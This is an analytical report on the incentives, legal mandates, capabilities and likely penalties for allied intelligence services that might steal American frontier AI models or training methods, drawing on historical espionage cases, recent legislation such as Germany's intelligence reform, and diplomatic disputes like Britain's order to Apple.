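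American spying on allies had more visible consequences after Snowden's leaks. After reports that Angela Merkel's telephone had been tapped, Germany tried and failed to negotiate an agreement against mutual spying. In 2014 it ended a government contract with the American telecoms company Verizon and told the CIA's chief officer in Berlin to leave. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the telephone tapping in 2015 for lack of evidence. That year Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, restricted what it shared with the NSA from a joint listening station after a parliamentary inquiry found problems with the cooperation. It reportedly resumed full sharing within about eight months.

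Brazil's president called off a state visit to Washington, and three months later Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion fighter contract. Brazilian officials said the spying had hurt Boeing's chances, though Saab's aircraft was also cheaper.

| Government caught | Main penalty | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (Pollard, 1985) | Partial suspension of intelligence cooperation | About a month |
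| Israel (Pollard, 1985) | Loss of the plan to index aid | Permanent |
| Israel (Recon/Optical, 1986) | $3 million in arbitration | One payment |
| France (target list, 1993) | An American company missed an air show | One event |
| United States (in France, 1995) | Withdrawal of five people | Less than a year of public tension |
| United States (in Germany, 2013–14) | Expulsion of the CIA's chief officer, a lost contract | One to two years of public tension |
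| United States (in Brazil, 2013) | A cancelled visit, perhaps a lost $4.5 billion contract | President visited 20 months later |

### Why the penalties were light

The governments needed each other, and American officials admitted this about Israel. Joseph Sullivan, another diplomat in ADST's collection, recalls that Washington decided to resume most cooperation despite the case because doing so was in its own interest. The Christian Science Monitor's sources also mentioned the strength of the pro-Israel lobby in Congress, which few other allies could match.

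If harm alone had determined the penalty, Israel's would have been much heavier. The spying behind the French list may have done little harm, but Pollard passed on more than 800 highly classified documents, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called his case one of the most damaging in American history.

The United States has punished allies for years over other disputes. In 1986 it suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand, which had effectively banned visits by American nuclear ships, and it restricted intelligence sharing with the country for more than two decades. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system that might have collected data on the aircraft, and Turkey was still outside the programme six years later.

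New Zealand and Turkey had both adopted public policies that they refused to reverse. Israel apologised, returned documents and called the operation unauthorised, which let Washington treat the matter as closed. An ally caught with a stolen model could likewise apologise, call the theft unauthorised and promise to delete the model. American officials could not be certain that it had deleted every copy, just as they could not be certain that Israel had kept no photocopies. The consequences for the ally would probably last longer if it kept using the model or gave it to a national developer.

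### What Washington could withdraw

An allied service would probably be most reluctant to lose the intelligence it receives. *Germany seeks broader spy powers to counter rising hybrid threats* (Rinke and Marsh, 2026) reports that Thorsten Frei, the head of the German chancellor's office, said in February 2026 that Germany had stopped many recent attacks only because of intelligence from allies. He called information "the only hard currency that counts" between services. Frei was arguing for wider German spying powers, so he had a reason to stress this dependence, and he did not say how much of the help was American. The cabinet approved those powers in August, and DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) reports that they should take effect in early 2027. They may eventually make Germany less dependent on its allies' intelligence.

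Washington can stop sharing intelligence quickly. In March 2025 it paused sharing with Ukraine, a partner at war, to press it towards peace talks. It resumed about a week later, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. The pause was not a response to spying, but it showed Ukraine how much it could lose within days.

American officials have also threatened to share less intelligence with treaty allies. In 2019 the ambassador to Germany warned Berlin that intelligence cooperation would suffer if it let the Chinese company Huawei help build its 5G network. Britain received similar warnings but allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020. It reversed the decision six months later, less because of the warnings than because American sanctions on chips had made Huawei's future equipment less reliable. Washington is not known to have cut intelligence to either country.

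**Restricting advanced chip sales** would be a fitting penalty for stealing training methods, because an ally needs many processors to use them. The Biden administration's abandoned three-tier rule would have capped sales even to allies such as Poland and Israel. In 2021 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, and this caused no visible break between the two governments. The department could do the same to a company that had received stolen methods. But an intelligence service could keep running a copied model if it already had the 50 or so servers required.

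Cutting off **cloud services** would be a much less targeted response. *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* (Besch and Varma, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure. It describes Washington's ability to interrupt that infrastructure as a "kill switch", but using it would damage American companies in their largest foreign market. In the closest example, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague reportedly lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after Washington sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* cites recent statements that cloud services would run for at least six months after an order to cut them off, which would leave time for diplomacy.

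**Model access** can end the same day, as it did under the June 2026 directive. Washington could withhold new cyber models from just the offending government's agencies rather than repeat that order for a whole country. This would cost American developers very little because the country's businesses would keep their access. The ally would lose lawful access to the successors of the model it had stolen, and its copy would soon be out of date.

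Washington could use trade terms to punish an ally without announcing it. Besch and Varma argue that the European Union accepted a lopsided trade deal at Turnberry in 2025 partly to keep American protection and Washington's involvement in Ukraine. An American negotiator who knew about a theft could ask for more in unrelated talks, and the public might never learn why the ally gave way. A Supreme Court ruling on tariff authority has since complicated parts of Washington's agenda, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*.

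### Britain's order to Apple

The best recent test of American tolerance is the order Britain issued to Apple under its surveillance laws, though that was a legal demand rather than a theft. The dispute has continued for almost two years.

In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly required Apple to remain able to provide access to any user's iCloud data, anywhere in the world, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts. Apple offers an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so that the company cannot read their files. Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead of weakening it.

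Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs urged the administration to reconsider cybersecurity arrangements and intelligence sharing with Britain if Britain did not back down. *Wyden and Biggs Urge New Intel Chief Gabbard to Protect Americans’ Communications*, from Wyden's office, quotes a British parliamentary committee's view that the balance of advantage in the partnership with the NSA is "overwhelmingly" in Britain's favour. Britain therefore had a great deal to lose when it issued the order.

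In reply, the Director of National Intelligence (2025), Tulsi Gabbard, wrote that neither Britain nor Apple had told her about the order before the press reported it. She had asked lawyers whether the order was compatible with an agreement that lets investigators in each country request data directly from companies in the other. Their initial view was that Britain could not use the agreement to demand Americans' data. Gabbard called such a demand a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy, but also said relationships with foreign intelligence partners were vital to national security.

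President Trump said Britain's demand was like something you hear about with China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it, according to Defense One's *UK ‘agreed to drop’ demand that Apple install an encryption backdoor* (2025). Bloomberg's *UK Drops Demand for Apple Encryption ‘Backdoor’ on Americans* (2025) noted that this removed a dispute between the two governments as they tried to finish a trade deal.

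Two months later the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the first order but issued another, aimed at British users. Apple filed a new legal claim, which Privacy International learned about in August 2026. Britain let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the details with Congress, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson complained that this secrecy "needlessly" strained relations.

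On 19 November 2026, three judges confirmed in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the British government had given Apple a secret encryption notice, which the government had refused to admit for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hold a hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson defended the notice as a way to keep existing access to criminals' data.

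American pressure thus made Britain narrow its demand, but Britain is not known to have lost any intelligence or trade benefit. An ally might conclude that it can risk angering Washington and retreat if necessary. That conclusion would be safer for legal compulsion than for theft. Britain wanted data about users, not Apple's technology, and it could point to a published law. It could also placate Washington by exempting Americans, while a government that had already copied a model would have no similar compromise to offer.

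### What allies could withhold in return

Washington would also have to consider what the ally could do to it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies produce most of the specialised memory that AI processors use, and German and Japanese firms supply optics and chemicals. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without these countries.

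In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) proposed in December 2026 that Europe use this leverage directly. Europe would deny ASML's machines to the United States unless it got access to advanced American models, and would talk to China if that failed. The threat is weaker than it sounds because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwanese factories, so an embargo on the United States alone would not stop their production. Machines that factories already own would keep working for some time, although they need ASML's maintenance.

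The United States can also put pressure on the Netherlands over lithography, because ASML's most advanced machines contain American technology. Reiners (2026) warns in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the company could face renewed American pressure to cut its sales to China. Martindale (2026) reports in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* that the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in June 2026, but that disagreements remained over restrictions in the MATCH Act, a proposed American law on chip equipment.

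Hosting American military bases gives more countries leverage over Washington. Besch and Varma count about 70,000 American military personnel and more than 30 permanent bases in Europe, and note that the United States sought to use allied bases in its 2026 campaign against Iran. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) points out that Europe is also both a vast market for American technology and a co-producer of it.

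In January 2026, when President Trump was pressing his claim to Greenland, the EU threatened to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure. Markets fell, and Trump backed off. Besch and Varma credit the threat, but acknowledge that few Americans had supported his plans.

Allies have a lot of leverage over the United States when they act together, but an ally caught stealing a model on its own could not use much of it. Many Americans would probably want a response, and other European governments might not want to risk a trade war to protect the culprit. If France were caught, for example, it could not order the Netherlands to withhold lithography machines or Germany to close American bases.

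### Declining trust

An ally that expects to lose American support anyway has less to fear from discovery. Besch and Varma report that in many major European countries, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell by 20 points or more in one year after Trump's return. Only 30 per cent of French and German respondents expect the United States to have a positive influence on the world over the next decade.

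Intelligence services don't always share the public's view, but Denmark's military intelligence service came to a similar one. In its December 2025 annual assessment, it wrote that the United States was using its economic power, including tariff threats, to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. Denmark had particular reason for concern because Greenland is part of its kingdom. It has also been one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so its service knew the relationship well.

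If an ally values everything it gets from Washington at 100, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of losing all of it whatever it does, discovery puts only 70 at risk. In the earlier example, the model had to be worth 1.2 times the damage of being caught, so the threshold falls from 120 to 84. These numbers are invented. Few allies expect to lose everything, so for most of them declining trust probably reduces the damage from discovery by less than 30 per cent.

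The loss of trust that makes an ally more willing to steal may also make Washington less forgiving if it discovers the theft. American officials resumed cooperation with Israel partly because they still considered it a friend. A president who thinks that allies exploit the United States might treat a theft as proof, and might enjoy publicising it.

### Why AI might bring heavier penalties

American officials increasingly treat frontier models as part of national defence, so they would be less likely to dismiss a theft as ordinary commercial rivalry. They would also worry that if the ally guarded the weights badly, China could steal them without getting past the developer's security. Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme over a similar fear, although nobody had shown that Turkey had leaked anything.

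A light penalty might also encourage other allies to attempt similar thefts. Few countries could have used Pollard's documents as Israel did, but dozens could run a copied model. To deter them, Washington might punish the first ally it caught more severely than the damage justified. The punishment would deter other governments only if they knew about it, and letting them know might expose how Washington had discovered the theft.

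Prosecutors would probably charge the people and companies involved. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals trade secrets for a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. An organisation can be fined up to three times the value of the secret, including the research costs it avoided. For a model that would have cost $1 billion to develop, the fine could reach $3 billion. An intelligence service would probably never pay, but a national developer with American customers and investors might have to.

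Washington would also have reasons for restraint. A copied model loses most of its value within months, and an ally that used one secretly for its own defence might do little harm to American security or to the developer's sales. A harsh response could also push the ally towards Chinese models, which Washington would like even less. Spying on a developer's plans would probably bring a protest and perhaps an expulsion, as similar spying has before. If the ally stole weights or passed methods to one of its own companies, Washington would be more likely to cut off its access to new American models and chips, which it could do without closing a base or ending the exchange of intelligence about Russia.

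### What the developers could do themselves

A developer could act without waiting for the government. It could close the accounts of the ally's agencies, stop sending unreleased models to the country's testers, or move staff and computers elsewhere. American technology companies have already taken comparable steps. Apple withdrew its encryption feature from one country in response to a government demand. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly Unit 8200, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The same month, Anthropic barred companies that were mostly Chinese-owned from using its models, wherever they were based.

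Cutting off a government agency would hurt a developer far less than cutting off a whole country. An agency might pay a few million dollars a year, while a large ally's businesses and citizens might be worth billions. A developer with shareholders would probably cut off the agency and keep selling to everyone else. The agency could still buy access through an intermediary, but it would have to hide its purpose from a company that was looking for it.

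The ally could also turn to a competitor. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon after Microsoft's investigation began. OpenAI might be willing to sell to a service that Anthropic had banned, particularly if the evidence against that service was secret. A ban by all the leading developers would hurt the ally much more, but they would probably impose one only if Washington asked.

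## Which allied services have the mandate, the skill and the opportunity

Israel and New Zealand are both American allies, but Israel has a large signals-intelligence unit and took American designs in the 1980s, while New Zealand's services are small and depend heavily on the other members of the Five Eyes. A forecast that is right about one would probably be wrong about the other, so it makes more sense to ask about particular services than about allies in general.

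Spying abroad usually breaks the law of the country where it happens. A service in a democracy still needs authority from its own government, and the statutes that govern the service show what its lawyers could approve.

### What the law lets them collect

Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, to act for national security, to help prevent or detect serious crime, and "in the interests of the economic well-being of the United Kingdom". GCHQ may use the economic purpose only in relation to people outside the British Islands, which would include the staff of an American developer.

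The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows warrants to intercept messages or break into computers on grounds of economic well-being only where national security is also at stake, so helping a British start-up would not by itself justify such a warrant to steal a training method. The Record's *Germany moves to give spy agencies hacking and sabotage powers* mentions a British immunity provision that also lets the government authorise otherwise unlawful acts abroad. A minister has to sign in either case, usually the foreign secretary, who is also responsible for relations with Washington. A British service would therefore find it hard to ignore the harm that discovery would do to the rest of the government.

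Australia's and New Zealand's laws also mention economic well-being. Canada's signals intelligence law does not, and defines foreign intelligence in terms of international affairs, defence and security. Canada has no overseas human intelligence service comparable to MI6.

French law comes closer than British law to permitting what French intelligence did for Bull, because the internal security code allows the services to use surveillance to promote as well as defend France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests". The code does not explicitly authorise a service to give foreign secrets to a company, and France has accepted the G20 principle against doing so by digital means. Still, a French official could easily describe frontier AI as a major scientific interest.

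Israel has no published statute setting out the purposes of Unit 8200 or the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, so outsiders have to judge these purposes from what Israeli services have done. The bureau that ran Jonathan Pollard existed to collect scientific and technical intelligence, and Israel disbanded it after his arrest.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service collects information about foreign countries, but its economic mandate is mainly to stop industrial secrets from leaking. Japan has had no separate foreign intelligence service since the Second World War. The coalition that took office in October 2025 agreed to create one by March 2028.

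All of these governments could justify spying on a frontier developer to learn what its models can do, because a model that can break into the networks of banks or power companies is a security matter. None of their laws plainly authorises stealing technology for a domestic company, and German law comes closest to forbidding it outright.

### Germany's new intelligence law

The mandate of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, is to gather information about other countries that matters to foreign or security policy (Bundesregierung 2020). Since 2016 German law has forbidden the BND to intercept foreign communications to gain "competitive advantages", which counts as economic espionage under the law. The ban concerns interception, so it does not clearly cover obtaining documents in person from an engineer.

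The latest reform alarmed technology companies well before it reached parliament. heise online's *BND should be allowed to hack IT giants and monitor internet nodes* relayed German press reports that an early draft would let the BND secretly enter the systems of companies such as Google, Meta or X if they refused its requests. The BND could do this even inside Germany if necessary to defend against hostile cyberattacks.

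The draft was about companies that refuse to cooperate with surveillance, and the BND would be seeking data such as their users' messages. It was not permission to take an AI model, although Google and Meta both train them. A service that reads a customer's email or questions to a chatbot learns about the customer without obtaining the model's weights or the methods used to train it.

Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, reviewed the 707-page July draft of Germany's intelligence reform law at the request of a civil-liberties group. According to his review, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026), the BND could secretly enter the systems of a telecommunications provider in Germany if the provider had disobeyed an order or was controlled by a foreign company, as O2 and Vodafone are. The drafters assumed that a foreign parent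 company would tell its German subsidiary not to cooperate. Google might count as a telecommunications provider because it runs an email service, but a company that only sells access to a model probably would not.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 August 2026, and the Bundestag, the lower house, first debated it on 24 September. By 1 October the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked for changes, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026). The Bundestag passed an amended version on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. Every vote in favour came from the governing parties, according to the roll call in the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026).

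Most of the Greens abstained, but they did not object to a stronger foreign service. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) quotes their spokesman Konstantin von Notz as saying that the BND must work on equal terms with its partner services. He objected mainly to the plans for intelligence work inside Germany.

After the Bundestag's vote, the bill had to go back to the Bundesrat. *Data on demand* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, gives 18 December as the last possible date for the Bundesrat's final decision. The government was in a hurry because the Constitutional Court had given it until the end of the year to correct the BND's rules for intercepting communications between Germany and other countries.

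The bill passed by the Bundestag lets the agencies hack foreign systems, shut down the servers of hostile state hackers and sabotage an adversary's supply chains, according to *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026). To hack, they will need advance approval from the Independent Control Council, an oversight body whose court-like panel grows from six members to twelve. Martin describes several late amendments but no change to the clause on telecommunications providers, so the power in that clause has probably survived in some form. The digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the fact that the draft did not generally require companies to decrypt data or build back doors, as Apple feared Britain's order would.

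The sabotage powers have little to do with American companies. According to The Record, the cabinet's version let the BND use them only after its president formally identified a particular state as a sustained and deliberate threat to Germany. That finding would lapse after 12 months, and operations would have to target that state.

The BND's power to hack a developer in California predates the new law. According to about:intel, a forum on intelligence policy, the BND has been allowed since 2021 to break into any computer system abroad that it expects to yield relevant intelligence, provided this serves its lawful aims. It may now be easier for the BND to call an AI company relevant.

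The July draft names AI among the technologies that can pose a significant threat. It also lists the German and European economies, and the supply of critical technologies, among the things the BND should protect, according to the *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) from the BDI, Germany's main industry federation. A BND lawyer could use these clauses to justify finding out what an unreleased American model can do. Schantz doubts that a threat from AI always has the international dimension the constitution requires, so a court might narrow the clauses. Civil-liberties groups have said they plan to challenge the law.

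The draft also lets the BND pass information to German companies. The BDI mentions only protective purposes, such as keeping critical infrastructure running and guarding businesses against espionage. If the BND learned that a new model could break into a German power company, it could warn the company. Nothing in the BDI's account suggests that the BND could give a stolen training method to a German developer. Schantz summarises his objections to the reform in 14 points, none of which concerns the ban on economic espionage. Such a thorough critic is unlikely to have missed its removal, so the ban has probably survived too.

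German ministers have justified the reform partly by the country's dependence on its allies. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop relying on foreign services for tips about planned terrorist attacks. In *Es reicht nicht aus, nur Informationen zu beschaffen* (Hackenbruch and Ziedler, 2026), Thorsten Frei, then head of the chancellor's office, said that Germany needed the law to act from its own strength. The dependence is deep. The BND told the Constitutional Court that it used at least 100,000 search terms at a time to pick out communications, and 50 to 60 per cent of those terms came from allied services.

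Wanting to depend less on Washington does not imply wanting to spy on it. The government's stated targets are Russia, China and Iran, and no minister has publicly suggested using the new powers against American developers.

### What published rankings say about skill

Two well-known assessments compare countries' cyber power. In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research organisation in London, assessed 15 countries in seven areas, including intelligence and offensive capability, and sorted them into three tiers. Only the United States made the top tier. The Belfer Center at Harvard University ranked 30 countries in 2022, mostly by scoring public data on each country's aims and capabilities.

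| Country | IISS tier, 2021 | Belfer Center rank, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Second | 4th |
| Australia | Second | 5th |
| Canada | Second | Outside the top ten |
| New Zealand | Not assessed | Outside the top ten |
| France | Second | 9th |
| Germany | Not assessed | Outside the top ten |
| Israel | Second | Outside the top ten |
| Japan | Third | Outside the top ten |
| South Korea | Not assessed | 7th |

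The Belfer ranking is a poor guide to who could get into an AI company. It scores countries on breadth, including domestic surveillance and influence over international rules, and it relies on what governments disclose. That probably explains why Israel, which is secretive and specialised, ranks so low. Vietnam came eighth, ahead of France, though few specialists would consider Vietnamese intelligence more dangerous than French intelligence. The IISS tiers fit the historical record better, but they depend on the analysts' judgement and put Canada in the same tier as Israel.

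Both assessments also predate AI models that can find software flaws better than almost any human specialist. Services that now have such a model may be considerably stronger than their rank suggests, and those without one may be weaker.

Money is unlikely to stop any of the larger services. *Germany's Reform of Foreign and Military Intelligence*, from the Berlin research group interface, puts the BND's budget at €1.51 billion after an increase of €350 million. RAND's figure for a standard operation by a leading service is $10 million, less than 1 per cent of that budget. The interface paper also says that in 2020 the BND was already collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at a large exchange in Frankfurt, but intercepting traffic in Germany is a different skill from getting into a well-defended network in California.

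Neither ranking measures how good a service is at recruiting people. Recruitment probably matters more than hacking for obtaining training methods, because an engineer can carry them in their head. The French and Israeli services have the best-documented record of using people to get American technology, though that record is mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s.

### Openings that only a friend has

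An allied intelligence officer may be able to meet an AI researcher at a conference in their own country, whereas a Chinese officer who wants to meet one has to worry about the FBI. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened or announced offices in London, Paris, Munich, Tokyo and Seoul, and Google and Meta have research staff in several allied countries. An office's intelligence value depends on who works there, because a research team may know how the next model is being trained, while a sales team knows prices and customers.

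Cloud companies also run American models in European and Asian data centres, partly because customers want their data to stay nearby. This can put a copy of the weights in an allied country. The local government then has legal authority over the building, but the company still controls the copy, and the government would have to defeat the company's security to take it secretly.

Government testers have even closer access to the most advanced models. Several other allies, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and France, have set up AI safety or security institutes, but none is known to receive unreleased models as regularly as Britain's AISI. Testers usually query a model through an interface without holding the model file. They learn what the model can do, which is the aim of awareness collection, but little about how the developer built it. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security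 Centre, part of GCHQ, so British intelligence may learn about dangerous capabilities without spying.

Many of the developers' own employees are foreign, which matters because allied services have mostly collected American technology through people. But foreign citizenship is very weak evidence that any one of them is a spy, since almost none will ever work for an intelligence service. A developer that treated every allied citizen as a suspect would lose many of its best researchers.

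Investors from allied countries have another kind of access. The Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and South Korea's SK Telecom has invested in Anthropic. A large investor may hear about products and spending plans early, and some of that would interest an intelligence service. But owning shares doesn't entitle an investor to see weights or training code, and an investor that passed on confidential information would risk its own investment.

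### Why close access can make spying less likely

These openings make an operation more likely to succeed. They can also make it less worthwhile, because a service that learns what it needs lawfully gains less from stealing, and its country has more to lose if Washington finds out.

Suppose each service in the table below has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Discovery would do 40 units of damage to the distant ally, which gets little from Washington, and 100 units to the close one. The numbers are invented and exclude the operation's own cost.

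| Service | Chance of success | Value of the material | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant ally with no lawful access | 15% | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Close ally with lawful access | 40% | 40 | 16 | 30 |
| Close ally after losing lawful access | 40% | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The close ally is far more likely to succeed than the distant one, but the operation makes sense only for the distant ally while the close ally has lawful access. That changes if Washington withdraws this access. The material then becomes more valuable to the close ally, which still has its contacts and knowledge of the company. It may also have less to lose, because it has already lost part of what it feared losing.

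Britain was briefly in a similar position in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. There is no sign that British intelligence responded by spying, and a minister got the request withdrawn. But if Washington cuts off its closest allies, it risks encouraging them to spy.

To reduce the incentive to spy, lawful access also has to provide what the service wants. Testing a model, as AISI does, mostly reduces the need for awareness collection. It reduces the value of the weights much less, because the service still has no model of its own to use.

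### How the allies compare

Britain probably has the best mix of skill and opportunity, and the strongest reasons not to target the developers. It has access to models before release, its services work alongside the NSA, and it has no domestic developer that could make full use of stolen insights. The Five Eyes services are widely understood not to target one another, although no published treaty forbids it. Australia has comparable skill but less contact with the developers. Canada has a developer, Cohere, but no overseas human intelligence service to recruit sources on its behalf. New Zealand has neither a frontier developer nor much reason to risk its place in the partnership.

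**France** meets more of the conditions for theft than any other ally. Its intelligence law covers the promotion of scientific and industrial interests, its services have taken American technology for a French company before, and Mistral could use what they stole. France also shares less intelligence with the United States than Britain does, so it has less to lose and would find a theft easier to hide. These points show that France could attempt a theft and might gain from it, but no public source shows that the DGSE has tried or plans to.

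**Israel** has a similar record, and Unit 8200 could run a copied model without help from a company. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services because it objected to how they were used. An American supplier could not disable a copied model running on Israeli servers. But Israel depends more than France does on American weapons and political support. It has also gained a great deal from American technology companies' research centres in the country, and a serious case of theft could drive them away.

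**Germany** has a growing foreign intelligence service, the BND, and a plausible legal basis for watching AI developers. But it specifically bans economic espionage, has no developer near the frontier, and relies heavily on American intelligence. There is therefore little reason to expect Germany to steal a model, even with the new law. Learning about models that threaten German infrastructure fits the BND's mandate much better.

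**Japan and South Korea** have good reasons to want advanced AI, and their companies could use stolen methods. But Japan is still building a foreign intelligence service, and South Korea's service has to devote much of its effort to North Korea. Both countries rely on American military protection. Both can also offer the developers investment, and South Korea can offer memory chips, so they have more to bargain with than most allies.

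The Gulf states are partners rather than allies, and their access to AI developers comes mainly through investment. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The Gulf governments have less shared intelligence to lose than the Five Eyes do, and Saudi Arabia has used insiders at an American technology company before. But they need American chips for their data centres, and stealing from a company they had invested in could reduce the value of their own shares.
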